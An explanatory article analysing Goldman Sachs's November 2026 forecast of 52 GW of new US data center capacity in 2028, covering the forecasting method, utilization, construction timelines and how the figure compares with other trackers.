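# Goldman Sachs's forecast of 52 GW of new US data center capacity in 2028

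## What Goldman Sachs forecast and what the number measures

In November 2026, commodity analysts at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that about 52 gigawatts (GW) of new data center capacity could come online in the United States in 2028. That is nearly three times the 18 GW they expected the country to add in 2026. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Its capacity is the most electrical power it is designed to draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or a billion watts.

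Hongcen Wei and colleagues in Goldman's commodities research team made the forecast in a note to clients dated 24 November, *US Data Center Power Demand: Accelerated Growth Through (At Least) 2028* ("the November note"). The team writes for investors, and in May Wei, Struyven and Dart (2026) gave them a forecast that ran to 2027, in *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge*. Because the November note went to clients, the public knows it through news reports. The most reliable is a short Reuters story, which The Business Times ran as *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand* and Business Standard ran as *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

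According to Reuters, Goldman said that an additional 52 GW of US data center capacity "could come online in 2028". The analysts called this an upside risk to power and gas demand, meaning that demand could turn out higher than the existing forecast. They also reported that US data center capacity and demand had both grown by nearly 30% so far in 2026, and that data centers had contributed more than a third of the growth in total US power demand. More growth could tighten power markets, leaving less spare generating capacity. It could also raise gas consumption, since gas-fired plants produce about 40% of US electricity. The analysts saw this as support for the high gas prices they already expected between 2028 and 2030, but added that policy changes after the midterm elections could reduce the risk.

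Several of the most striking figures do not appear in the Reuters story. They come from summaries on two aggregator sites, Head Topics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026) and, in Chinese, 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026). Both have the 18 GW for 2026, and both report that developers have not yet started building about half of the capacity due in 2028. Head Topics alone has three further details:

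- The additions in 2028 would be more than five times those of 2025.
- Goldman's estimates already allow for the usual rate of delays and cancellations.
- The bank's gas outlook assumes average additions of only 28 GW a year from 2027 through 2035.

The two summaries agree wherever they overlap, but this is weak confirmation because they probably rest on the same original story. Goldman's other figures offer a better test. In October the bank forecast 64 GW of US capacity at the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. Subtracting the 18 GW reported for 2026 leaves 46 GW at the end of 2025. *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), the bank's public article on its May forecast, gives 2025 demand as 31 GW and uses the assumption that data centers draw 70% of their capacity, which implies about 44 GW of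 capacity. By our calculation, the two estimates of 2025 capacity are within 2 GW of each other, so the 18 GW figure was very likely reported accurately.

The phrase "more than five times" matches the May article less closely. The article gives 8.5 GW of additions in 2025, and 52 GW is about six times that. Goldman may have raised its count for 2025 since May, or the phrase may loosely describe a fivefold increase, which would make the 2028 figure six times the 2025 one.

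### Why AI data centers draw so much power

In an older explainer, Goldman Sachs estimated that data centers worldwide used about 55 GW of power. Cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power over the internet, accounted for 54% of that, traditional business functions such as email and storage for 32%, and AI for 14%.

Analysts at S&P Global expect the training of AI models to account for most of the new data center capacity planned for the near future. Training produces a model from data, and for a large model it uses many thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Answering users' requests afterwards takes more computing. The chips draw far more power than ordinary server processors, and engineers pack them close together because they must exchange data constantly. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat, so the building also needs power for cooling.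 American Action Forum's *AI Data Center Power Surge Shifting Trends Toward Natural Gas* lists cooling alongside computing as part of the load.

This is why Goldman's analysts expected growth to come from "increasingly larger physical footprints and higher power density" (more power for each square foot of floor) as well as from more buildings. Head Topics gives averages of 16 MW per building in 2020, 31 MW in 2026 and 49 MW in 2028.

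Those averages let us roughly separate the two causes. If they describe newly opened buildings (the summary leaves this unclear), then 18 GW in 2026 means about 580 buildings and 52 GW in 2028 means about 1,060. We calculate that the number of buildings would rise by a little over 80% and their average size by a little under 60%, which together produce the near-tripling. For the forecast to hold, construction firms would have to open almost twice as many buildings as in 2026, each considerably harder to supply with power.

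Both aggregators report that Virginia and Texas would together account for 36% of the 2028 additions. That is nearly 19 GW, about as much as Goldman expected the whole country to add in 2026.

### Capacity, demand and energy

People quote data center figures in gigawatts or terawatt-hours, and a figure in gigawatts can refer to two different things. A single building of the size Goldman expects for 2028 illustrates these distinctions.

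The building's capacity is 49 MW, the most it can ever draw. Its power demand is what it does draw, either on average over some period or at the hour of heaviest use. Demand divided by capacity is the utilization rate. At the 70% that Goldman assumed in May, the building would draw about 34 MW on average. Energy is demand multiplied by time, so 34 MW over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to about 300 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill.

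Data centers draw less power than their capacity for several reasons. Designers size the electrical supply for the worst case, when every machine is working on the hottest day of the year. Operators often install computers in stages after a building opens. The load also varies with the work, and the S&P Global analysts describe AI training's load profiles as "volatile, spiky".

Utilization is easy to confuse with occupancy, the share of available space or power that customers have taken. A fully occupied data center can still draw only 70% of its capacity. In the older explainer, Goldman Sachs put occupancy at around 85% in 2023 and projected that it could peak above 95% in late 2026.

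The 70% assumption connects Goldman's capacity forecasts to its demand forecasts. In May the analysts expected roughly 95 GW of capacity at the end of 2027, and 70% of that is about 66 GW, which matches their demand forecast for 2027. So the demand figure for a year seems to describe demand at the end of that year, when all of the year's new buildings are open. Average demand over the year would be lower.

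We calculated the result below by applying the same rate to the 2028 forecast, because neither Reuters nor the aggregators report a demand figure for the 52 GW.

- 52 GW of capacity × 70% utilization = about 36 GW of power demand
- 36.4 GW × 8,760 hours = about 319 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy in a full year

One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects the whole country to use 4,306 TWh in 2026, up from 4,216 TWh in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. One year's new data centers would add about 7.4% to US electricity use. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts power plant generation in 2026 at almost 4,390 TWh, and the new centers' use would be about the same proportion of that. They would use about a fifth as much electricity as all American homes.

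The EIA expects total US consumption to rise by 90 TWh in 2026 and 64 TWh in 2027, and it names data centers as a main cause. The 319 TWh is about twice those two increases combined.

The 319 TWh figure assumes that all 52 GW runs for twelve months, which could first happen in 2029. If developers opened the buildings at an even pace through 2028, the new capacity would use about half as much that year, or 160 TWh. The full-year figure would be about 273 TWh at 60% utilization and 364 TWh at 80%. Where a data center has its own power plant on site, some of the electricity never passes through the public grid.

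Annual energy is less pressing for grid operators than peak demand, because they must have enough power plants for the hour of highest demand, usually on a hot summer afternoon. In May Goldman Sachs projected that data centers' share of this summer peak would rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 5.3% in 2026 and 8.5% in 2027. The 2027 figures imply a national peak of about 776 GW. Another 36 GW from the 2028 additions would equal nearly 5% of that peak, by our estimate a larger share than all US data centers had in 2025.

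### Additions in a single year

Several outlets have misreported the 52 GW figure. The headline and summary of a Head Topics article present it as total US capacity by 2028, although the body correctly describes it as capacity added that year. It can't be the total, because in October Goldman already expected the country to have 64 GW at the end of 2026.

A second error is harder to spot because it correctly treats the 52 GW as an addition but spreads it over several years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 wrote in *高盛：美国数据中心建设热潮有望持续至2028年，推高电力与天然气需求* (2026) that US capacity could grow by 52 GW by 2028. The article that finanzen.at ran as *Goldman Sachs Sees 52 More GW of Data Center Power in 2028* (2026) correctly uses "in 2028" in its headline, but its text has "up to" 52 GW coming online "through 2028". The slip is understandable because the Reuters headline uses "through 2028", and the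 title of the November note uses nearly the same phrase, to describe how long the rapid growth would last. "Up to" is a separate distortion because it turns an estimate into a ceiling that Reuters did not report.

Two sources directly support reading the 52 GW as a single-year figure. Reuters wrote "in 2028", and another Chinese summary, 中财网's *高盛研报：数据中心热潮将引爆美国天然气需求* (2026), gives the 52 GW for 2028 alone. The comparison with 18 GW in 2026 also makes sense only if each figure covers one year.

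The arithmetic also indicates that the 52 GW would be added in 2028 alone. In October, Goldman forecast 90 GW of capacity at the end of 2027, 26 GW more than at the end of 2026. If 52 GW were the total added from 2026 through 2028, the first two years would account for 44 GW, leaving 8 GW for 2028. Annual additions would then fall from 26 GW to 8 GW, yet the analysts wrote of "growth acceleration". If the total covered only 2027 and 2028, additions would be 26 GW in each year, which is not acceleration either.

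The table lists Goldman's figures in order. The additions for 2024 and 2025 are capacity that developers completed, according to the May article. An asterisk marks our own inferences.

| Year | Capacity added (GW) | Total at year end (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.4 | – |
| 2025 | 8.5 | about 46* |
| 2026 | 18 | 64 |
| 2027 | about 26* | 90 |
| 2028 | 52 | about 142* |

The 142 GW is the sum of the October forecast for the end of 2027 and the 52 GW from the November note. It is approximate because the analysts may have changed their 2027 figure between the two notes. Developers would add nearly three times as much capacity in 2028 as in 2026, an increase that the headline of the first 中财网 summary mistakenly attributes to power demand. Total capacity would grow to about 2.2 times its end-2026 level by the end of 2028, and demand would grow in the same proportion if utilization stayed the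 same.

At 70% utilization, 142 GW of capacity would draw about 99 GW, or roughly 870 TWh over a full year. That is a fifth of the electricity the United States uses today. Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a Department of Energy estimate that American Action Forum cites, and the department expected them to use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. The comparison is inexact because the 870 TWh describes the first full year after the 2028 buildings open, and total US consumption will have grown by then. Even allowing for those differences, if Goldman's forecast comes true, data centers will soon use well over the department's upper estimate of 12%.

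## Construction schedules: how the 52 GW is calculated

Goldman Sachs's commodity analysts start with a list of data center projects and their planned opening dates. They add up the capacity due in each year, then reduce the total to allow for delays and cancellations. Goldman explained this method in May 2026. Press reports of the November note give the 52 GW figure for 2028 but not the inputs, so readers have to infer them from the May version.

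### The project list

The list comes from Aterio, a Vancouver data company founded in 2023. Aterio tracks data centers that developers are running, building or planning in the United States and Canada, and updates its records daily. For each site, it records the location, permit progress, the construction status announced by officials or developers, and what satellite images show. Forecasting capacity also requires knowing how much power each building can draw and when it will open, but developers often publish neither.

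Microsoft's three campuses in Catawba County, North Carolina, show how Aterio estimates capacity when information is missing. Its *Microsoft Restarts 810 MW North Carolina Data Center Build After Seven-Month Pause* takes the design from public notices of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which show five 48 MW buildings on each campus, or 720 MW in all. Comparable Microsoft buildings have about 20 backup generators each. From that count, and after allowing for cooling, electrical overhead and spare equipment, Aterio estimates about 54 MW per building, or 810 MW in all.

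The analysts used satellite images to estimate the opening date. Work had stopped for about seven months, but images from early 2026 showed activity on all three sites again. The analysts judged that the first buildings were unlikely to open before the third quarter of 2027 and would more likely open between late 2027 and March 2028, with the other twelve following in phases.

Entries like this are less certain than a total in gigawatts suggests. The higher capacity estimate is 12.5% above the lower one. If the same gap applied to the whole 2028 list, 52 GW on the broad measure would be about 46 GW on the narrow one. A delay of a few weeks could also move Microsoft's first buildings from the 2027 total to the 2028 total.

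Some entries are based on much less information. In its January update, Aterio (2026) described a rezoning request for a 31-building campus with an undisclosed operator. Earlier filings had listed about 300 MW for seven buildings, so Aterio scaled that figure up to estimate 1.3 GW for the campus.

Aterio's *About our Data Centers Dataset* describes a statistical model that does the same job more systematically, predicting a building's capacity from its floor area and other features. The model's typical error is 12.7, presumably in megawatts. That is large for one building, since the average is 31 MW, but over hundreds of buildings the errors should mostly cancel unless they are mostly in the same direction. They might be, because nearly all the 2028 buildings are planned or half-built, and the company found that such data centers need more power for their size than older ones and that many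 of them did not fit the usual pattern.

The satellite images are most useful for catching delays early. Aterio's *U.S. AI Data Center Development Reaccelerates in January* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Project Rainier, where about 260 MW looked ready to start in the fourth quarter of 2025, instead of the roughly 520 MW implied by the earlier schedule.

### The discount for delays and cancellations

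In May the list had 19 GW due in 2026 and 69 GW in 2027, according to a Korean summary of the client note by Wei and colleagues and an article by 陳 for the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. Developers had opened only 8.5 GW in 2025, about an eighth of the amount scheduled for 2027.

To judge how reliable Aterio's schedules are, the analysts compared past schedules with what developers then opened. About 72% of the data centers due within the following four quarters had opened on time, and the share was lower for later dates. For the forecast, the analysts assumed more cautiously that about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year would open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years.

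Part of the shortfall comes from duplicate entries on the list, because a developer who wants one data center often applies in several regions and builds only at the best site. Among projects that developers do intend to build, shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay.

For 2027, half of 69 GW is 34.5 GW, a little less than the 36.3 GW that Goldman forecast. The difference probably comes from where the two rates meet. In May, with first-quarter results already in, the next four quarters ran from April 2026 to March 2027. The first quarter of 2027 would then get the 60% rate and the remaining three quarters the 50% rate. Our reconstruction assumes that the 69 GW was spread evenly over the year:

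- January to March 2027: 17.25 GW × 60% = 10.4 GW
- April to December 2027: 51.75 GW × 50% = 25.9 GW
- Total for 2027: about 36.2 GW

The same reading fits the 2026 forecast. Developers opened 2.2 GW in the first quarter, and Goldman expected another 11.5 GW, or 60% of 19 GW, in the last three, for a total of 13.7 GW. The published forecast is 13.6 GW. This reading assumes that 19 GW was still on the schedule after March, although both reports give 19 GW as the figure for the year. Applying the historical 72% to a full-year schedule of 19 GW would also give 13.7 GW. Because the 2026 forecast fits both readings, the 2027 forecast is better evidence.

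Goldman's public web article describes 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027 as "scheduled", but these are its forecasts, already discounted from schedules of 19 GW and 69 GW. Adding them to the about 44 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 gives 94 GW, which is close to the article's forecast of roughly 95 GW for the end of 2027. Because Goldman also expects only 50–60% of scheduled capacity to open on time, a reader who takes "scheduled" literally will discount the 2027 figure a second time and get about 18 GW.

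The discount does not account for what happens to capacity that arrives late. A building due in December 2027 that opens in March 2028 counts toward the 2028 total instead of the 2027 total. Our reconstruction matches Goldman's full 2027 forecast without including any late arrivals from 2026. Aterio moves delayed projects to new dates, so each new edition of the schedule reflects delays that have already happened. But the schedule Goldman used in November 2026 could not reflect delays that occur during 2027.

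Slow construction in 2027 can make 2028 a bigger year, and in Texas the effect could be large. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, forecasts data center capacity for ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, by checking a sample of projects one by one. In its base case, capacity (including cryptocurrency mines) rises from 35.8 GW in 2027 to 43.9 GW in 2028, an addition of about 8 GW. In its low case, projects open one or two years later and some fail, so capacity reaches only 19.4 GW in 2027 but rises to 39.8 GW in 2028, an addition of about 20 GW.

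### The settings behind the 52 GW

Goldman's analysts still discounted the schedule in November, according to Head Topics, but none of the reports gives the rate.

If the analysts kept the 50% rate, the schedule for 2028 would have contained about 104 GW. This is an inference, because no report of the note gives an undiscounted figure for 2028. At a 60% rate the schedule would have contained about 87 GW, and at 40% it would have contained 130 GW. A rate below 50% is quite possible for the last weeks of 2028, which in late November 2026 were slightly more than two years away. The May article gives no rate for capacity that far ahead.

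The 104 GW inferred for 2028 looks high compared with the count in Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Rystad, an energy research firm, found 300 GW of announced capacity planned for 2027–2030, including 191 GW for 2029 and 2030. That leaves 109 GW for 2027 and 2028 combined, only 5 GW more than the figure inferred for 2028 alone. Either Aterio's list is much longer than Rystad's, or Goldman applied a discount smaller than 50%. A longer list is plausible, since Aterio counted almost 170 GW of newly announced capacity in 2025.

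Rystad Energy's own discount is close to Goldman's. Rystad expects developers to build 121 GW of the planned 300 GW by 2030, including 49 GW, or only about a quarter, of the capacity planned for 2029–30. By subtraction, they would build 72 GW, or about two-thirds, of the 109 GW planned for 2027–28. But Rystad also expects nearly a third of that 72 GW to miss its planned year. By our calculation, roughly 45% of the capacity planned for 2027–28 would open in the year intended, compared with Goldman's 50%.

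The 70% utilization rate affects only the power demand that follows from the 52 GW, not the 52 GW itself. Goldman seems to have kept the rate roughly the same. In October, Goldman forecast that demand would grow by 12 GW, or 38%, in 2026 and by another 17 GW in 2027, according to CNA. This implies demand of about 61 GW from 90 GW of capacity at the end of 2027, a utilization rate of 67%.

Outside estimates fall on both sides of 70%. The research group Epoch AI puts the average draw of large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) uses a range of 50–80%. Metered figures from Texas are much lower. For sites with several years of records, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the highest load levelled off at 40–50% of the grid connection approved by the utility or ERCOT, and that the average daily load stayed near 20%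 for almost three years. These percentages are not directly comparable with Goldman's, because an approved connection can be larger than the data center behind it and the wider sample of 54 sites included only six AI facilities. The slow climb is still relevant because, on Goldman's figures, more than half of US capacity at the end of 2028 would be less than two years old.

### Larger buildings, and where they would stand

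The average new building in the forecast has 49 MW of capacity in 2028, almost the same as each of Microsoft's buildings in Catawba County. The average grew by about 12% a year between 2020 and 2026, and would have to grow by about 26% a year from 2026 to 2028 to reach 49 MW. A campus of five such buildings has about 245 MW, compared with 80 MW for five buildings of the average 2020 size. The 52 GW is therefore equivalent to more than 200 of these larger campuses opening in full within twelve months. Because the buildings are larger, pausing or moving a project also removes more capacity from the year's total.

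If Virginia and Texas split their 36% share of the forecast evenly, each state would add about 9 GW in 2028, more than the whole country added in 2025. For Texas, this is within the range Rosenberg and colleagues found.

Virginia is harder to check. According to figures from the real estate firm CBRE, reported in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (2026), the Atlanta area overtook Northern Virginia in the first half of 2026 with nearly 2.9 GW under construction. Northern Virginia, the largest data center cluster in the world, therefore had less than 2.9 GW under construction by this count. CBRE mostly leaves out data centers that companies build for their own use, so the true figure was higher, perhaps much higher. Developers are also moving to other parts of the state. Aterio's *Digital Realty Land Deal, Microsoft Virginia Campus, and AWS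 Restart* (2026) lists a 12-building campus planned in Goochland County and three more Microsoft buildings in Clarksville, near the North Carolina border. For Virginia to add 9 GW in 2028, developers would have to start a great deal of new construction soon after mid-2026.

### Can the unstarted half open in time?

About half of the 2028 capacity was not yet under construction when Goldman published the November note. Goldman's analysts put the typical building time at 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, and in May they added that heavy spending could shorten it to as little as a year. These building times give the latest dates on which work could begin:

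| Opening date | 24-month build | 18-month build | 12-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January 2028 | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| End of June 2028 | June 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| End of December 2028 | December 2026 | June 2027 | December 2027 |

A building not under construction by 24 November 2026 could open only in the last five weeks of 2028 if it takes 24 months to build. If it takes 18 months, it could open from late May onward. The unstarted half could open throughout the year only if construction takes one year.

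Developers would also have to start a very large number of buildings each month. Half of 52 GW is 26 GW, or about 530 buildings of 49 MW. If each took 18 months to build, developers would have to break ground on all of them between late November 2026 and the end of June 2027, or about 74 a month. By Goldman's figures, developers were opening about 48 a month in the US in 2026. If each took a year, the window would be 13 months and the rate would be about 41 a month. In either case, developers would be starting buildings for 2029 at the same time.

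This assumes that "half" means half of the 52 GW, which is the natural reading of Head Topics' wording. If the analysts meant half of the undiscounted 104 GW schedule, developers would already have 52 GW under construction, enough to meet the forecast if they finished nearly all of it on time.

A few data centers are built within a year, but this is rare. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes one example, on a New Jersey campus that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts. The campus's first building had 50 MW, about the average that Goldman expects for 2028. DataOne planned to finish it in four months with precast parts, but late deliveries stretched the plan to six. The shell went up very quickly,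 but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer, and half of the cooling units were still not in place in mid-December 2025. The building took 10 or 11 months, which SemiAnalysis calls very fast by industry standards.

Other estimates of the usual construction time overlap with Goldman's. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate of 12 to 18 months from the data firm Sightline Climate. Developers in Texas told Rosenberg and colleagues that construction took 18 to 30 months, after four to six years of planning and permitting. Knuhtsen and colleagues allow more than four years from buying land to opening. So the unstarted projects could open in 2028 only if they already have land, and most would also need permits and a power supply in place.

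Aterio reported in July 2026 that the data center company Digital Realty had acquired 1,440 acres in Kansas for a campus. Digital Realty has an agreement with the utility Evergy for 600 MW by early 2028. A project like that could break ground after the November note and still open within the year.

Projects can also stall after construction begins. Microsoft's North Carolina sites stood idle for seven months, and Amazon paused a Virginia project for more than eight months before resuming in June 2026. At the usual construction pace, much of the 52 GW would open in the second half of 2028, so a delay of one or two quarters would push a large part of it into 2029.

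### Does the discount hold at 52 GW?

Project lists overstate what developers will build, sometimes by a wide margin. In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large electricity users, most of them data centers, to a grid whose record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of data center demand there as "phantom". One of their examples is Data City in Texas, a 5 GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site.

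Goldman's starting point is better than a queue of connection requests because Aterio checks permits and images. But speculative projects are a bigger problem for 2028 than for earlier years. A project with no customer or equipment can't plausibly open within months, so careful forecasters assign it a later date. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or beyond. The 2028 schedule may therefore contain a larger share of weak projects than the schedules Goldman used to estimate its discount.

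Uptime Institute, which tracks projects above 100 MW worldwide, discounts planned projects more heavily. It expects developers to build half of them, and half of those built to reach their planned capacity, so it concludes that only 25% of planned power will be in active use. On a schedule of 104 GW, that rate would give 26 GW, half of Goldman's forecast. The comparison is rough because Uptime's list includes proposals with no firm date, and its 25% figure leaves out power from projects that reach only part of their planned size.

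Lists also omit real projects. SynMax, which sells a rival tracking service, tested this in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* using a September 2025 list of 168 projects, with 11 GW due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time, but about 10 GW opened across the market because another 5.3 GW came from projects that were not on the list. Halving the list's total would have correctly predicted the capacity from listed projects, but little more than half of the market total. Since the missing projects opened within ten months, most were probably already under construction when the list was made. Looking two years ahead leaves more time to add omitted projects to a list, but also more time for new ones to appear. Goldman's analysts named unlisted projects as a reason why additions could exceed even the schedule, particularly in later years.

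On-time rates vary by tracker. SynMax's 50%, over a horizon of less than ten months, is well below the 72% that Goldman found for a full year. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that, of 110 projects Sightline Climate counted as due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, which leaves 64% on time. Sightline expected delays to 30–50% of projects in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list is full of speculative projects. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers lease out.

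This suggests one rate for every project is too crude. A hyperscaler's half-finished building will probably open close to its scheduled date, while a project for which an unknown developer is still seeking rezoning probably won't. The right average rate depends on the mix of projects, which is changing. Goldman's rates have already missed in both directions. By October it had raised its 2026 forecast well above what the 60% rate gave in May, and its 2027 figures implied fewer additions than before.

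The rates also rest on a short record. Developers opened 6 to 9 GW a year in 2024 and 2025, in smaller buildings than those due in 2028. Aterio has existed only since 2023, so unless it reconstructed older schedules, few of the opening dates it recorded two years ahead had passed when Goldman set the 50% rate. Delays in a small market are largely unrelated, but when hundreds of larger projects need the same transformers, electricians and grid connections at once, a shortage delays many of them together, so the on-time rate should fall as the schedule grows. Heavy spending by hyperscalers should raise the rate, since they can order equipment early and pay for faster work. On a schedule of 104 GW, each change of ten percentage points in the on-time rate moves the forecast by about 10 GW, more than developers opened in 2025.

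## What has been built and how much electricity it uses

Developers opened 6.4 GW of US data center capacity in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, by Goldman Sachs's count. They opened another 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, about the same pace as in 2025. Goldman Sachs forecasts 52 GW of new capacity in 2028, about three times the total for those nine quarters.

Goldman's analysts said that US capacity had grown by nearly 30% "year-to-date", according to a Reuters story in The Business Times. Capacity was 46 GW at the end of 2025, so that growth added 13 to 14 GW and brought the total to almost 60 GW. About 11 GW of the new capacity opened after March, more than in all of 2025.

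Goldman forecasts a total of 64 GW at the end of 2026, so another 4 to 5 GW would have to open. Whether that is realistic depends on when the analysts' data end, which Reuters does not say. If the data run to the date of the note, developers had five weeks left and would have to open capacity at about three times the year's average rate. If the data end in late September, opening 4.5 GW in the fourth quarter would match the quarterly average for the first three. Head Topics describes the 30% as growth over twelve months, but that reading would lower the current total by only about 1 GW.

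Another figure attributed to the November note is a rise of 12 GW, or 33%, in a year. That implies growth from about 36 GW to 48 GW, so developers would have to open another 16 GW in a few weeks to reach 64 GW. None of the published reports explains the mismatch. The figure does not refer to power demand either, since Goldman put demand at only 31 GW for 2025.

The 33% figure may be an old growth rate for 2025. Goldman's numbers imply about 37 GW of capacity at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 its analysts put that year's additions at 12.4 GW, which is 33% of 37 GW. This is a guess, and Reuters' "nearly 30%" is safer to use.

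### How Goldman's counts have changed

By May 2026, the analysts had lowered their figure for 2025 from 12.4 GW to 8.5 GW. The October 2025 tally, which also used Aterio's records, had included 4 GW still expected that year.

The explanation for the drop from 12.4 GW to 8.5 GW depends on whether the 12.4 GW included the 4 GW due in the last quarter. If it did, developers had opened 8.4 GW by October, and almost everything due in the last quarter was delayed until 2026. If it did not, the analysts later removed nearly a third of the capacity they had already counted as open. Delays cannot explain that, because they don't affect buildings that have already opened. The analysts would have had to correct their data or change what they counted. Switching from Aterio's broad measure of a building to its narrow one would not account for the drop, since the two differ by only 12.5% in its Microsoft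 example.

The near-match between 8.4 and 8.5 GW favors the first explanation, and there is direct evidence of delays late in 2025. The data center company Core Scientific told investors that it would deliver 250 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of that year. Knuhtsen and colleagues show a satellite image of its campus in Denton, Texas, from 29 October 2025, in which several buildings had no cooling equipment. Permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware had slowed the work. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* lists all seven buildings as running by the middle of 2026. A tracker that relied on the company's schedule would have counted this capacity in the wrong year.

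Counts also change when a tracker finds buildings it had missed. According to Construction Dive (2026), the number of operating data centers listed by the research firm Cleanview rose by 124% between March and August 2026. Developers can't have built that many in five months, so most of the increase must have come from Cleanview adding existing data centers to its list. Goldman's analysts face the same problem whenever Aterio adds an older building to its records.

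Goldman's next revision came in October 2026. CNA (2026) reported that the bank had raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 59 to 64 GW and lowered the one for the end of 2027 from 95 to 90 GW. The analysts described the outlook through 2027 as "largely unchanged", which is fair for the total. The yearly additions behind it changed much more:

| Year | Additions forecast in May (GW) | Additions implied in October (GW) |
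|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13.6 | 18 |
| 2027 | 36.3 | 26 |

Only about 1 GW of the increase for 2026 can come from a higher count of older buildings. The rest comes from faster construction than the analysts expected in May, which suggests that their 60% on-time rate was too cautious for projects close to completion.

The cut to the 2027 forecast matters more for the 52 GW forecast. If the analysts kept their on-time rates, we calculate that about 45 GW was on the 2027 schedule in October, about a third less than the 69 GW in May. Some of the 24 GW difference may have opened early, in 2026, and developers may have canceled some. Much of it probably moved to 2028, which would raise Goldman's forecast for that year. The 2028 schedule could shrink in the same way during 2027.

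### How much is under construction

Satellite images can be used to check Goldman's figures without relying on developers' timetables. The most useful count for this purpose is in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Cleanview examines new images of every US data center campus each month and records when construction begins, which it defines as the foundation and steel going up, not the clearing of land. In November 2026, it counted 65 GW in operation and 58 GW under construction.

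The first number is close to the 60 GW that Goldman's figures imply, and the second also fits. Goldman expected 4 to 5 GW more in 2026 and about 26 GW in 2027. Its analysts said that developers had started about half of the 52 GW due in 2028, or another 26 GW. If all of the 2027 capacity is also under way, the total is about 57 GW. Rystad Energy estimates that about half of the 109 GW planned for 2027 and 2028, or 54 GW, is under construction or already has a roof. Since the three firms count separately, their agreement is good evidence that work on this scale is under way.

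Whether the data centers open in 2028 depends on how fast they are built. According to Cleanview, developers started building 38 GW of capacity in the latest twelve months and 19 GW in the twelve months before. The total of 57 GW is almost exactly the amount now under construction, so a typical gigawatt seems to take about two years to build, the upper end of Goldman's range of 18 to 24 months.

At that speed, the buildings that open in 2028 will be those that developers started in 2026. Developers started a record 11.7 GW in the spring quarter and 8.4 GW in the summer quarter. The pace then recovered, with 4.6 GW started in October alone. If November and December match October, we estimate that developers will have started about 42 GW over the year. Even if every building opens on time, that is about 10 GW short of Goldman's forecast.

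Developers could still close the gap if they took only 18 to 21 months to finish some of the buildings they start in early 2027. Cleanview may also count a large building as under construction until its last part is finished, even if some of its computers are already running, which would make the two-year estimate too long. But three buildings, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, accounted for 1.6 GW of October's 4.6 GW, and without projects of that size the fourth quarter could fall well short of a record.

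Cleanview's data also suggest that the 49 MW average building size Goldman expects for 2028 may not describe new buildings alone. The 96 buildings that developers started in the spring averaged 122 MW, and the 65 they started in the summer averaged 129 MW. Cleanview may leave out many small buildings, which would raise its averages. But if Goldman's average covers all the data centers in operation, old and new, the country would have about 2,060 buildings at the end of 2026 and 2,900 at the end of 2028, by our calculation, and the ones added in between would average about 94 MW. Developers would then need roughly 550 new buildings in 2028, instead of the 1,060 they would need if new buildings averaged 49 MW.

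### Why Sightline's count is so much lower

*Data center outlook* (Wang, February 2026) was much more pessimistic. Sightline Climate, where Wang is an analyst, was then tracking 777 large data centers with a combined capacity of 190 GW. At least 16 GW was due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that was under construction. Because the other 11 GW had made no visible progress, Sightline expected 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late. For 2027, 21.5 GW had been announced and 6.3 GW was under construction.

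The 16 GW is a worldwide figure, according to both Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026) and Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026), though many readers took it for a US one. Most of the 5 GW under construction was in the United States, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the US part of Sightline's 2026 total at about 12 GW. The total leaves out data centers of 50 MW or less and any announced before 2024.

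Even so, the prediction now looks wrong. If 30–50% of the 16 GW were delayed, 8 to 11 GW would open worldwide in 2026, but by Goldman's count, developers had already opened 13 to 14 GW in the United States alone by the autumn.

Sightline's construction figures were probably much too low from the start. Knuhtsen and colleagues found in satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting the many buildings other developers were putting up for them. Sightline's figures for 2026 and 2027 total 11.3 GW, a fifth of what Cleanview counted in November. Developers started about 25 GW between April and October, which explains only part of the difference. Sightline seems to follow mostly large, publicly announced projects, and it misses much of the ordinary construction.

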